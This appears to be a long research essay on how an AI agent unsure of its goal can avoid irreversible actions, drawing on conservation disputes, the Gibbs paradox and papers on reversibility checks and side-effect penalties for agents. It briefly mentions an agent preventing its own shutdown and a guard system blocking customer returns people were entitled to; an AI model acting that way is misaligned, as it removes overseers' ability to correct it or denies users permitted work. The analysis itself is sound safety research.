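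Near went further and called the fish probably the most famous case of a "conservation species concept", in which people decide that an animal is distinct because of what the decision will protect. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who argued the case against the dam, took offence and answered in an interview with the radio station MTPR that a stringent economic review had unanimously found against the project. That is a good defence of stopping the dam, but it doesn't answer Near's charge about the fish. A better answer is that biologists in 1973 couldn't yet compare genomes and had to classify fish by their shape, as a post on the blog Jabberwocking points out. A new classification in 2025 therefore isn't evidence that anyone in the 1970s was dishonest.

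Legal Planet's *What Is a Species* (2025) points out that the Act protects subspecies and distinct populations as well as full species. The snail darter could be a subspecies or a distinct population, and Near and his coauthors concede that they don't know whether it should be protected. So the Court might have stopped the dam even if everyone had agreed with Near at the time.

If that's right, the protection could have survived an error in classifying the fish, because the law covered it under more than one description. A steward unsure how to divide up its fish could likewise protect the two basins' populations without first settling whether they are species. But the smaller the unit an agent protects, the more units there are and the less it loses with each one, and an agent that protected every shoal separately could never dig anything.

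The snail darter case also shows that a forecast of irreversible loss can be wrong. The Court assumed that completing the dam would wipe out the fish. Biologists moved some to other rivers before the flooding and later found more living elsewhere, and in 2022 the government took the fish off the endangered list. This doesn't make it a mistake to have taken the risk seriously in 1978, but the case can't be used as proof of what would have happened without protection, since TVA built the dam and the fish survived.

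Protection can also change when officials reinterpret a word, even if the animals have not changed. The Act forbids "taking" an endangered animal, which includes harming it, and for decades the regulations counted destroying habitat as harm if it killed or injured wildlife. In July 2026 the government repealed that definition. Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule* (2026) reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service now counts only acts aimed at a particular living animal as a "take". On this view, clearing habitat that no animal occupies is never a "take", whatever it eventually does to the species.

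The government calls this the best reading of the statute. In *Tweak to Endangered Species Act could allow widespread development* (Chaney, 2026), the law professor Sandra Zellmer replies that habitat loss is the main reason species need listing, so the new reading would defeat the Act's purpose. Seven lawsuits were pending by October 2026. *Repeal of the “Harm” Definition and New Service Memos* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that federal agencies must still consider habitat when they approve or fund a project. The change therefore matters most for private land. The Trump administration also proposed four rule changes that would make it easier to weigh economic costs when deciding whether and how to protect a species, according to *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (National Geographic, 2026).

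This is close to the idea called utility rebinding on Arbital. Both sides say their reading is faithful to the old text, and how much wildlife the law protects depends on which reading is chosen.

### Putting a price on unknown uses

If someone could estimate what unknown species are worth, we would have less need for rules like the safe minimum standard. The most serious attempts estimate their value as sources of new drugs. Many medicines come from plants, so a drug company might pay to preserve a forest in case one of its untested plants yields a new medicine.

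In 1996 David Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid worked out what one more species would be worth to such a company. Suppose the company tests species one at a time and stops when it finds the drug it wants. Each test costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth R. If the company already has n species to try, one more is worth

(pR − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ

An extra plant is worth the expected profit from testing it multiplied by the probability that all the others fail, because otherwise the company never gets that far. Suppose tests are free, a success is worth 100 and each plant has a one-in-ten chance. The first plant is worth 10, and the fiftieth is worth about 0.06. Making success rarer doesn't raise the value of an extra plant much, because then the test may not be worth its cost. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid chose the probability that made an extra species as valuable as possible,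 and used the relation between a habitat's area and its number of species to convert the result into a value for land. Even so, they valued land in western Ecuador, the most valuable of the threatened regions they considered, at $20.63 a hectare, and land in California at 20 cents.

Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small objected in 2000 that no sensible company tests plants at random. Botanists and ecologists can identify promising ones, and the company tests those first. A promising plant is valuable because it is likely to save the cost of many other tests. On their assumptions, a hectare in western Ecuador was worth up to $9,177, about 445 times the earlier figure.

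In 2006, Christopher Costello and Michael Ward traced most of the disagreement to the numbers that each team had put into its model, and much less to the order of testing. Using inputs they thought they could defend, they found that drug companies had little incentive to conserve land. That seems the most credible of the three conclusions, but it covers only the value of undiscovered drugs, not the value of pollination, beauty or whatever people will want in 2100.

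The argument about spares applies to the steward. The second lineage is worth little if either one could serve the owners' purpose for the lake's fish, but it may be worth a great deal if the owners want something that only one lineage has. The steward can't tell which is the case from the number of lineages alone.

### Choosing what to save

A conservation agency with a limited budget has to rank species even if it can't price them. Martin Weitzman proposed a rule in 1998, in a paper called "The Noah's Ark Problem". The agency should spend first on the species with the highest value of

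R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness, or how different it is from its nearest surviving relative, and it stands in for unknown value. U is the direct value people get from the species, ΔP is how much the spending would raise its chance of survival, and C is the cost. Weitzman compared species to libraries with overlapping collections, where losing a library matters more if no other library holds its books.

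Suppose a pike lives in a pond near the steward's lake. Its ancestors split from those of the lake fish 20 million years ago, while the two lake lineages split from each other only 1 million years ago. Let D be in millions of years, and let U be 0 for the pike and 2 for one of the lake lineages. The same sum of money would raise the pike's chance of survival by 0.1 or that lineage's by 0.5. The pike scores 20 × 0.1 = 2 and the lineage scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the pike comes first. If the other lake lineage then dies out, the surviving lineage's nearest relative is the pike. Its D rises from 1 to 20 and its score rises to 22 × 0.5 = 11, so it should now come first. An agent that ranks its options only once will miss this change.

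Reclassification matters here too, because the D of each lineage falls to 0 if biologists decide that the two are really one. The formula also assumes that the agency can add D to U, which requires an exchange rate between millions of years of evolution and human enjoyment. Nature has no such rate, just as the owners' instruction included no way to compare extra fish with a lost lineage.

Phylogenetic diversity, which the biologist Daniel Faith proposed in 1992, avoids this by leaving out direct value. It is the total length of the branches connecting a set of species on the evolutionary tree. In the example, the pike's branch is 20 million years long. The two lake fish share a branch of 19 million years and then have separate branches of 1 million each, which brings the total to 41 million. Losing the pike would remove 20 million years, while losing one lake lineage would remove only 1 million.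 Faith argues that longer branches hold more separately evolved features, including ones nobody has noticed, so keeping more of the tree keeps more possible future benefits. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, uses the measure as an indicator of the "maintenance of options".

Florent Mazel and colleagues tested part of this in 2018 on more than 15,000 species of mammals, birds and tropical fish. They picked sets of species for maximum phylogenetic diversity and counted how many combinations of traits, such as body size and diet, each set covered. On average, these sets covered 18% more combinations than random sets, but they did worse than random in over a third of comparisons. Faith and others replied that the measure is meant to retain features nobody has recorded, so results about recorded traits can't refute it. The reply is fair, but it makes the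 claim very hard to test. Rafael Molina-Venegas and colleagues offered some better evidence in 2021. They found that plants chosen for maximum phylogenetic diversity covered more kinds of known human use than plants chosen at random.

Merging the two lineages would remove about 1 million of the 41 million years of phylogenetic diversity, so a steward that used this measure to keep its options open would hardly object to the channel. Yet on the lineage reading, the merger is the disaster. Using a general measure of diversity protects what differs most by that measure, which may not be what the owners had in mind.

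### What an agent could borrow

The most useful feature to borrow is the separation between those who want the project and those who decide whether preservation costs too much. TVA wanted its dam, and a committee outside TVA turned it down. If a steward decides for itself when the losses from waiting have become unacceptable, it can always conclude that they have, particularly if it is 90% confident in the reading that favours digging. The owners could set the limit in advance, for example by telling the steward to leave the channel shut unless the catch falls below a certain level. Tellico suggests that they should also make the limit difficult to override.

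Species protection also works without anyone knowing what the species is for. A reserve that keeps a fish alive serves the future chemist, the angler and the person who just likes knowing that the fish is there. A steward that keeps both lineages alive also protects every reading of its instruction that depends on them, including readings it hasn't thought of. This works because those readings all depend on the same physical thing. If an agent is unsure what "fair" or "consent" meant in its instructions, there may be no single thing to protect.

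Readings of a goal are also harder to count than species. Biologists argue about where one species ends and another begins, but they can list the candidates, and Weitzman's rule and Faith's measure both start from such a list. An agent has no such list of readings. Two readings may turn out to be the same one in different words, and a single reading may split in two when the agent's world model improves again. Without a list and some way to measure the distance between its members, the agent can't tell whether a reading is a near-duplicate of another or the last of its kind.

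The parties in conservation disputes mostly agree on what extinction is. TVA and Plater disagreed about whether the dam was worth building, but both would have agreed that the snail darter was extinct if the last one had died. The steward's two readings differ on what counts as a loss. If the lineages merge and the lake fills with hybrids, the steward has lost nothing it was supposed to keep, according to the fish-count reading.

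## Does it depend on the world model whether an action can be undone?

An agent that wants to avoid irreversible actions has to be able to recognise them. Undoing an action means returning to an earlier state, but the physical situation is never exactly the same as before. The water in a lake, for example, will have moved. "The same state" can therefore only mean a situation that the agent's world model doesn't distinguish from the earlier one. So two agents with different models can watch the same action and disagree about whether anyone could undo it, without either being wrong about what happened.

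Let x be the complete physical situation before an action and y the situation after it. A model M assigns every situation to a state, written M(x). The action is reversible under M if the agent can get from y, without giving up too much, to some situation z, not necessarily x itself, with M(z) = M(x).

We can refine M by splitting some of its states in two. Situations that match in the finer model also match in M, but not always the other way round. So if the agent's abilities stay the same, every action that is irreversible in M is still irreversible in the finer model, and other actions may become irreversible too.

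Given a model, whether the agent can return to an earlier state is a fact about the world, not a matter of opinion. An agent can't recover a lost lineage by switching to a model that leaves lineages out.

### One lake, two verdicts

Suppose the lake holds 5,000 fish, and opening the channel would raise that to 6,000. In the steward's original model, the state of the lake is just the number of fish. If the owners changed their minds, the steward could close the channel, let them catch 1,000 fish and be back at 5,000. It would therefore count opening the channel as fully reversible.

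In the newer model, the state is a pair of numbers, 3,000 fish of one lineage and 2,000 of the other. After the lineages merge, the lake holds 6,000 hybrids. Catching 1,000 of them leaves 5,000 hybrids, and the steward cannot turn those back into 3,000 fish of one lineage and 2,000 of the other.

A steward with the one-fish model could do the two-period calculation correctly and still open the channel, because its model includes nothing it could learn by waiting or lose by opening the channel. The calculated value of waiting accounts only for losses that the model can represent. If the steward examined preserved specimens only after opening the channel, it might discover that there had been two lineages and that it had destroyed both.

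### Mixing two gases

The same issue has troubled physicists since 1875, when J. Willard Gibbs wrote about the mixing of gases. Suppose a partition divides a box in half, with gas at the same temperature and pressure on both sides. If the halves hold different gases, removing the partition lets them mix, and the entropy rises by nR log 2, where n is the total number of moles of gas and R is the gas constant. Entropy here measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with the quantities an experimenter observes. The increase means nobody can separate the gases again without leaving a change elsewhere. For one mole of gas in total at room temperature, separating them takes at least 1.7 kilojoules of work.

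If both halves hold the same gas, the molecules mix just as thoroughly, but the entropy doesn't change. For two different gases, the entropy increases by nR log 2 however similar they are, so the increase drops abruptly to zero when the gases are identical. This is known as the Gibbs paradox.

In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) argued that Gibbs had already explained the paradox. To restore a box of two different gases after they mix, one has to return the molecules that started on the left to the left. For a single gas, one only has to put the partition back, because everything the experimenter measures is then as it was before, whether or not the same molecules are on the left. When the gases become identical, the abrupt change is in "what you and I mean by the words 'restore' and 'reversible'".

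Jaynes illustrated this with two imaginary kinds of argon that differ only in that one dissolves in Whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet. Chemists today would treat mixing a bottle of each as no change, and every measurement they can make would be consistent with this. After the discovery of Whifnium, chemists would say that the same mixing increases the entropy, even if every atom followed the same path.

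They would also be right, because they could now get work out of the mixing. A Whifnium piston lets one kind of argon through while the other kind pushes it along. Chemists who just let the two kinds mix would waste that work. With a second piston that lets only the other kind through, chemists could get all of the available work, and they could separate the argon again by pushing both pistons back.

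In this story, the discovery that reveals a loss also provides a way to avoid or repair it. A finer model can therefore make an action easier to undo if it comes with new abilities. But the steward's genetic test tells the lineages apart without providing a way to recover them from a population of hybrids.

Jaynes's account is not the usual one; he says that in textbooks, the paradox is usually resolved by quantum theory. McGlynn (2025), writing about the parts of Gibbs's work that cause problems for students and teachers, calls Jaynes's treatment logically consistent. The argon example is hypothetical, but Jaynes noted that the discovery of isotopes was very nearly a real case of it, and that it led to confusion in textbooks about whether mixing isotopes should count as increasing entropy.

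The comparison with the lake is limited, because a model can be good enough for prediction and still leave out what someone values. Chemists who never use Whifnium can keep their old description of argon for ever and predict all their measurements correctly. The steward's old model also still predicts the number of fish correctly, but that doesn't justify keeping it if the owners cared about the lineages.

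### Did anyone bring back the dire wolf?

In 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences claimed to have reversed an extinction, which seems like the clearest case of something irreversible. It presented three pups as dire wolves, a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. According to Scientific American, its scientists sequenced DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, then edited the genome of a grey wolf.

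Boing Boing's *Colossal exaggeration scientist admits dire wolves are just big gray wolves* (2025) quotes Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, who described the animals as "grey wolves with 20 edits" and said that nobody can bring back an animal identical to a lost species. Colossal estimates that dire wolves and grey wolves share 99.5% of their DNA. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so on a simple count the other 0.5% is about 12 million letters.

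Whether the pups could undo the extinction depends partly on what a species is. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* reports that Colossal defines a species by its appearance, while most scientists define it as a group of organisms that can breed together and have fertile offspring. Nobody can run that test on an extinct animal. One can also define a species by descent. Live Science's *Colossal's de-extincted 'dire wolf' isn't a dire wolf* reports that the dire wolf's line split from that of wolves roughly 6 million years ago, and that the zoologist Philip Seddon puts the dire wolf in its own genus. National Geographic notes that Colossal's own preprint also treats dire wolves as more than an ancient version of today's grey wolves. If descent defines a species, no edited grey wolf can be a dire wolf, however much it looks like one.

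The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's experts on wild dogs, concluded that the pups are neither dire wolves nor proxies (approved stand-ins) for them. The group also reasoned that the new animals can't restore the dire wolves' ecosystem, because the mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves preyed on are gone. Colossal Biosciences' *IUCN SSC Alignment* argues that the project fits the IUCN's 2016 principles on proxies. Seddon, who chaired the working group that devised those principles, told the Science Media Centre that "for now extinction really is forever".

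This dispute is about evidence as well as definitions. The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean* quotes the specialists as finding no evidence that the animals resemble dire wolves even physically, so in their view Colossal's claim fails by Colossal's own standard. But the definition will matter more if the technology improves. An agent that identified species by appearance would accept a good enough likeness as a recovery, and would then have less reason to protect living species. It would do even worse in the lake, because the two lineages look alike and it would never have noticed that there were two.

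### Choosing a model to judge by

If the steward uses the most detailed model it has, nearly every action counts as irreversible. Even scooping up a bucket of water and pouring it back doesn't return the molecules to their old positions. A rule against irreversible actions would then forbid both the bucket and the channel, so it wouldn't help the steward choose between them. There may also be no most detailed model. In Jaynes's story, a better-informed chemist could discover that one of the two kinds of argon is itself a mixture, and the next chemist could find a further division.

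The coarsest model has the opposite problem. It has only one state, so every action in it is reversible, including draining the lake. The one-fish model is less extreme, but it also leaves out the loss of the lineages.

A more cautious policy would treat an action as irreversible if any credible model does. That would have saved the lineages as soon as the steward suspected that they existed. But each extra model can only add to the forbidden actions. If each model independently classes 5% of actions as irreversible, ten models rule out 40% of actions and fifty rule out 92%. Real models overlap, so the total would grow more slowly. Doing nothing isn't safe either, because under some model something disappears while the agent waits. If every option is irreversible under some credible model, the policy can't help the agent choose.

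The agent could weight each warning by how credible the model behind it is. It would then also have to know how bad each loss would be, and it can't get that from a model that only describes the world.

This suggests counting only losses that matter to at least one candidate goal. The case for attainable utility preservation rests on a strong version of this idea, which is that states of the world are the wrong level at which to define impact. If something scrambled a group of stars that nobody could ever reach, the state of the universe would change enormously, but it wouldn't matter to anyone. And a person who gets a $20,000 bonus finds it just as important whether or not they know what matter is made of. On this view, an event has a big impact on someone if it greatly changes their ability to get what they want. Their world model has to be detailed enough to represent what they want, but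 its other details don't matter. (A penalty based on relative reachability, which counts the states an agent can no longer reach, still depends on how the model divides up states.)

This policy gives sensible results for the lake. The bucket of water causes no loss on either reading, while the channel still causes a loss of 40 on the lineage reading.

The argument is most convincing for someone who knows what they want and has only changed their mind about what the world is made of. An agent in an ontological crisis can't tell how much of its goal it could still achieve. People who define impact by attainable utility accept this, and expect judgements of impact to become very uncertain until the agent works out what its goal refers to.

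Until the agent knows the goal, it can use a list of candidate readings instead. But it will ignore any loss that matters only on a reading it hasn't thought of. If the owners mainly wanted water clear enough to watch the fish in, and the steward hasn't considered that, it will treat muddying the water as harmless. Using a list still seems the best of the four policies, because it distinguishes the bucket from the channel by what the owners might lose from each. However, it replaces the problem of choosing a model with the problem of listing goals, which is also hard.

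### How software agents classify actions

Several papers from 2026 classify the actions of software agents, which are language-model programs that can edit files, book flights or query databases. An agent can't tell whether it can undo an action until somebody has written down what the action affects, so these papers show how much its judgment depends on that description.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies agents whose users change the instructions partway through a task. The steward is in a similar position if it learns what the owners meant after it has started work. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others have an exact inverse, as when the agent can delete a file it has created. Some, such as booking a ticket, can only be compensated for, in this case by cancelling and paying a fee. All other actions are irreversible. When new instructions arrive,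 the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them, goes back to just before that action and continues from there.

They tested this on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, in 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3. Another language model graded the results from 1 to 5. Going back to the earliest conflict scored 3.07 and starting from scratch scored 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance. But starting from scratch discarded an average of 11.4 finished steps per run, compared with 0.8 for going back to the earliest conflict.

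Zhai and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the burden of compensating for an action that conflicts with new instructions, or fully satisfy those instructions if the action is irreversible. The proof follows from how they define the classes, so it is only as reliable as the labels they assigned to the simulated tools in advance. The agent's search for conflicts skips any action with an exact inverse. Someone with the one-fish model would probably list "close the channel" as the inverse of "open the channel", so the search would skip the step that did the damage.

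In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set a stricter test for exact restoration. The agent needs a full record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. They sorted 536 tools into five classes, from "no effect" (333 tools) to "irreversible" (115). Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance and agreed with the original class for only 75 of 148 tools, rating 67 of the others as harder to undo. Waghmare and Sufi warn that this review wasn't an independent check and doesn't measure accuracy. Some of the disagreements were about the world model, because they came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

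They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent, some of which contained attacks, to see when their system would have stopped to ask for permission. They could link the harm to a particular action in 29 successful attacks. Their system would have asked before all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. It would also have asked nine more times in 1,209 harmless runs. The improvement came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a way for private data to leak. When they modelled the visit as ordinary reading, the result fell to 18.

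In their recovery experiments, whether an action counted as undone also depended on what they chose to measure. Git, a program that tracks versions of files, has a command that undoes a saved version and restores the files. But if the user was halfway through merging two versions, the command doesn't restore the markers that record the unfinished merge. Waghmare and Sufi caught this because they measured those markers. They didn't measure some other things, including Git's log of earlier positions, so a change there would not have counted.

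Restoring the earlier state can also be the wrong aim. In another experiment, an agent changed a file, and a second person then edited a different paragraph. In all four test cases, restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly and erased the second person's work. A test that only compared the file with its earlier state would have recorded a perfect recovery.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1 instead of using a label. A person writes an ontology that lists how each tool's effects can be reversed. An effect with an exact inverse scores w, that person's confidence in the entry. An effect that can be compensated for scores w × (1 − loss), and an irreversible effect scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, and the system blocks anything below 0.8. If w is 0.9, an action passes when the loss from compensation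 is 0.1 (a score of 0.81), but not when it is 0.2 (0.72).

POLAR was tested on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six language models. Average task reward went up in only eight of the 18 combinations of company and model. For the airline it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with four of the models, but for the shop it mostly fell, perhaps because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to ask for. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

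The gains may have come from refusing to act rather than from the ontology. In a further test with one of the models on the airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087, while the full system gained 0.080.

In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) distinguish the cost of the cheapest recovery that might work from the most that a guaranteed recovery could cost. In their example, a shopping agent places an order and wants to get back to having the item in its cart. If the order has shipped, returning it costs 10, and finding the item and adding it to the cart cost 1 each, so the cheapest recovery costs 12. But the item may become unavailable before the agent can add it, and the agent may have to search again any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

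They applied their tests to 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They found a possible recovery for 900, but could guarantee recovery at a bounded cost for only 383 of those. They showed that 158 were irreversible and could not classify the other 813.

Earlier work showed that if an action can turn several different starting states into the same end state, no single recovery plan can be guaranteed to restore all of them, whatever resources it uses, because the end state doesn't show which one to go back to. In the lake example, a population of hybrids is such an end state. But the result only covers starting states that the model distinguishes, and a model that records only the number of fish doesn't distinguish the ones that matter here.

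The schemes would classify the channel as follows, depending on what the person who wrote the description knew:

| Scheme | Author knows of one kind of fish | Author knows of two lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Exact inverse | Irreversible |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Hard to recover | Irreversible |
| Kang and colleagues | Score of 1, if the author is fully confident | Score of 0 |
| Canonaco and colleagues | Cost of closing the channel and removing the extra fish | No finite cost |

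Waghmare and Sufi's scheme does best with the one-fish description because it classes physical changes as "hard to recover", whatever they affect. It also treats any action missing from its list as irreversible. These crude rules offer some protection when the author has overlooked a distinction, which the more detailed calculations don't. The suggested policy for "hard to recover" actions would require the steward to ask the owners before opening the channel. But if the owners also thought the lake held one kind of fish, they would probably say yes.

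## Can an agent protect goals it has not yet identified?

The steward can name two readings of its instruction, but the owners may have meant something it hasn't thought of. A method that protects even goals nobody has listed would be safer. Reinforcement-learning researchers have proposed two such methods for a closely related problem. A designer tells an agent to cross a room quickly, forgets to mention the vase in the way, and would like to correct the instruction before the agent breaks anything permanently. Both methods penalize the agent for actions that change what it could do afterwards.

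### Counting the states an agent can still reach

One simple approach is to penalize an agent for making it hard to return to how things would otherwise have been. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out a flaw in this approach. An agent that breaks one vase can never return to a world with that vase in it, so it already receives the maximum penalty, and breaking a hundred vases would not increase it.

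Their replacement, *relative reachability*, looks at every state the agent might want to get to. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and something in between if the route is long or uncertain. The penalty compares the agent's actual state, x, with a baseline state, b, such as the one it would be in if it had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states s of max(reach(b, s) − reach(x, s), 0)

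The penalty counts only states that have become harder to reach. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus a constant times the penalty. It will therefore still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for doing so is large enough, but it will take a few extra steps to walk around a vase.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, where an agent has to push a box out of its way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent can still move the box afterward. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the simple penalty was the same for both and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer route, because a box stuck in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

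In the lake example, suppose the steward's model includes the water level, which the steward can set to low, medium or high, and whether the lineages are separate or merged. This gives six states, all of which the steward can currently reach. After a merger it can reach only three, so the penalty for opening the channel is 3/6, or 0.5, if we ignore how long each route takes. A model without lineages has only three states, all still reachable after the channel opens, so the penalty is 0.

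Adding detail to the model can weaken the protection too. Suppose the model also records which of seven colours the hybrids are, and the steward could breed them to be any of the seven. There are then 21 merged states but still only three with separate lineages. The penalty falls to 3/24, or 0.125, although opening the channel destroys exactly what it did before.

Krakovna and colleagues recognised that people care about some states much more than others, and suggested learning a weight for each state from human feedback. They also conceded that the exact calculation, which considers every pair of states, is impractical for anything much more complex than a gridworld.

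### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of *auxiliary goals*, which the agent protects without pursuing. Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), the reward for taking action a in state s is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where both sums run over the auxiliary goals.

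- R(s, a) is the primary reward, which comes from the goal as the designer wrote it.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i. It is the largest total discounted reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action a now and pursued only that goal afterwards.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step, so each difference measures what action a changes compared with doing nothing.
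- The sum under the line is the scale, which stops the penalty from growing just because someone measures all the auxiliary goals in smaller units. It requires auxiliary rewards to be positive.
- λ sets how much the penalty counts, and reflects roughly how far the designer distrusts the primary goal.

The vertical bars mean that the formula penalizes gains as well as losses in what the agent could achieve. Without them, an agent about to be switched off could prevent the shutdown without penalty, since staying on would only increase what it could achieve. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal for each state and a penalty only for losses.

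In the lake example, the two readings can serve as the auxiliary goals. Suppose the steward has a digger for today only. If it does nothing, the channel stays shut for good, and the attainable utility is 100 on each reading. Opening the channel would raise this to 110 on the fish-count reading and lower it to 60 on the lineage reading. The changes add up to 50 in absolute value and the scale is 200, so the penalty is 0.25. If the primary reward for opening is 0.2 and λ is 1, opening is worth −0.05 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the steward leaves the channel shut.

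If the fish count is the only auxiliary goal, the change is 10 and the scale is 100, so the steward receives a small penalty of 0.10, even though the change is an improvement. Opening is still worth +0.10, so the steward goes ahead.

Choosing λ is also difficult. In the gridworlds of the 2019 paper, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and the agent could then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. In the lake example, the steward would do nothing until λ fell below 0.8, and then it would open the channel. This procedure will select a harmful action whenever that action is the only useful one.

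### Why protect random goals?

Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1, rather than choosing from a list of things the designer might have meant. They found that protecting these goals tends to protect the correct one even if it isn't in the set.

Their explanation is that very different goals often depend on the same things. A broken machine is no use for making any kind of widget, and someone who has gone hiking can't get to the airport quickly, whatever they wanted to do there. If the attainable utilities of most goals rise and fall together, protecting a small sample should protect most of the others. In one gridworld, protecting five random goals was enough to keep the agent from wedging a crate in a corner. Without this correlation, one would expect to need an enormous number of random goals before drawing one that protected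 the crate.

This argument works best for damage to almost every goal. Merging the lineages is a different kind of loss, because it raises value by 10 under one reading and lowers it by 40 under the other. The more an action helps some goals at the expense of others, the less an agent can learn from a sample of goals about the one that matters.

### If the true goal will be revealed later

In 2019, AUP had an intuitive motivation but no precise problem to solve. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) proposed one. A human knows the true goal, and an assistant has only a probability for each possible goal. At some step t, the human reveals the true goal. Until then, the assistant learns nothing about the goal, and its actions don't affect when the human reveals it. An Uber driver with no passenger is in a similar position, and does well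 to wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

Once the assistant knows the goal, R, it should simply follow the best policy for R. If it is in state s_t at that point, the rest of its future is worth V*_R(s_t), the optimal value of that state for that goal. With a discount factor of γ, its total is therefore

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(s_t−1) + γᵗV*_R(s_t)

Before the human speaks, the assistant has to behave in the same way whatever the true goal is. The states it passes through therefore don't depend on R, and we can average each term over the possible goals separately. Write R̄(s) for the average reward of a state and V̄*(s) for the average of its optimal values. The assistant should choose its early actions to maximise

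E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(s_t−1) + γᵗV̄*(s_t)]

where E averages over when the human might speak and over where the assistant's actions might lead. This is the main theorem of the paper in a slightly different notation. Everything before the last term is the reward the assistant can expect while it doesn't know the goal. The last term is its average ability to pursue the possible goals once it does, and it contains the option value. As in the economists' two-period model, the assistant chooses the best policy for each goal first and the averaging comes afterwards.

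The theorem gives the same answer for the lake as the earlier calculation. Suppose the steward can open the channel in any period, and the owners will say next period what they meant. If the steward does nothing now, it can still attain 109 on the fish-count reading (opening the channel a period late adds 9) and 100 on the lineage reading. Weighted by the steward's credences, the average is 0.9 × 109 + 0.1 × 100 = 108.1. If it opens the channel now, the average is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 60 = 105. The net gain from waiting is therefore 3.1.

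If the human will never speak, the best the assistant can do is maximise the average reward. At the other extreme, if every state has the same average reward, only the ability to pursue goals later matters.

The problem becomes easier to solve if the human has the same probability, p, of speaking at every step. The assistant can then treat it as an ordinary problem with a known reward,

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄*(s)

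and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The sooner the assistant expects an answer, the more weight it should give to states from which it could do well on many goals. For the lake, the threshold for p is the same 14% as before, so the steward should keep the channel shut if it expects to wait less than about seven periods for an answer, and otherwise open it now.

Turner and colleagues also rewrote this reward as the average reward minus a penalty for lost ability, measured against what the assistant could have attained under some baseline policy. The penalty's coefficient is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the human speaks at each step, so it is 1 when p is 50% and 9 when p is 90%. This closely resembles AUP, with the coefficient in place of λ. It suggests that λ should depend on how soon the designer expects to correct the agent, as well as on how much the designer distrusts the goal.

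But AUP doesn't follow from the theorem. Turner and colleagues say they haven't derived any existing method as a solution to the game, and that the choice of baseline and the decision to use absolute values remain matters of judgement. In the theorem, an increase in ability counts in an action's favour, whereas AUP penalises it. The theorem also uses the probabilities of the possible goals, which Turner and colleagues admit are hard to specify. They hope that methods such as AUP give reasonable results whatever those probabilities are, but they haven't proved it.

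AUP and the theorem can give different answers about the lake. If the steward can dig in any period, AUP compares 110 and 60 with 109 and 100, so the penalty is 41/209, or about 0.196. This is just below the primary reward of 0.2, so the steward opens the channel. When the digger was available for only one day, the penalty was 0.25 and the steward refrained. Being able to dig later is a reason to wait, but here it lowers AUP's penalty for digging now. AUP counts the gain in fish from opening the channel now toward the penalty, and that gain falls from 10 to 1 when the steward can dig later.

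### What the experiments found

In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues tested AUP by this standard in two gridworlds, Options and Damage. In Options, the agent could push a crate into a corner on its way to a target square. In Damage, it could bump into a person walking back and forth. The AUP agent had 20 random auxiliary goals. They compared it with an ordinary agent whose only goal was to reach the target, scoring both on 1,000 other random goals that neither had seen. For each of these goals, they added the reward an agent would have earned in its first ten steps to the most it could still earn after learning the goal.

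| | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Goals on which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Mean advantage of AUP | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage of AUP | 10.27 | −0.03 |

In Damage, the AUP agent did better only about half the time. Its average was still positive because it did much better on a few goals. Turner and colleagues didn't know why the two worlds gave such different results. The test was also quite favourable to AUP, because they drew the 1,000 new goals in the same way as the 20 auxiliary ones, by assigning a random number to each state. The goals of a lake's owners probably aren't random in this way.

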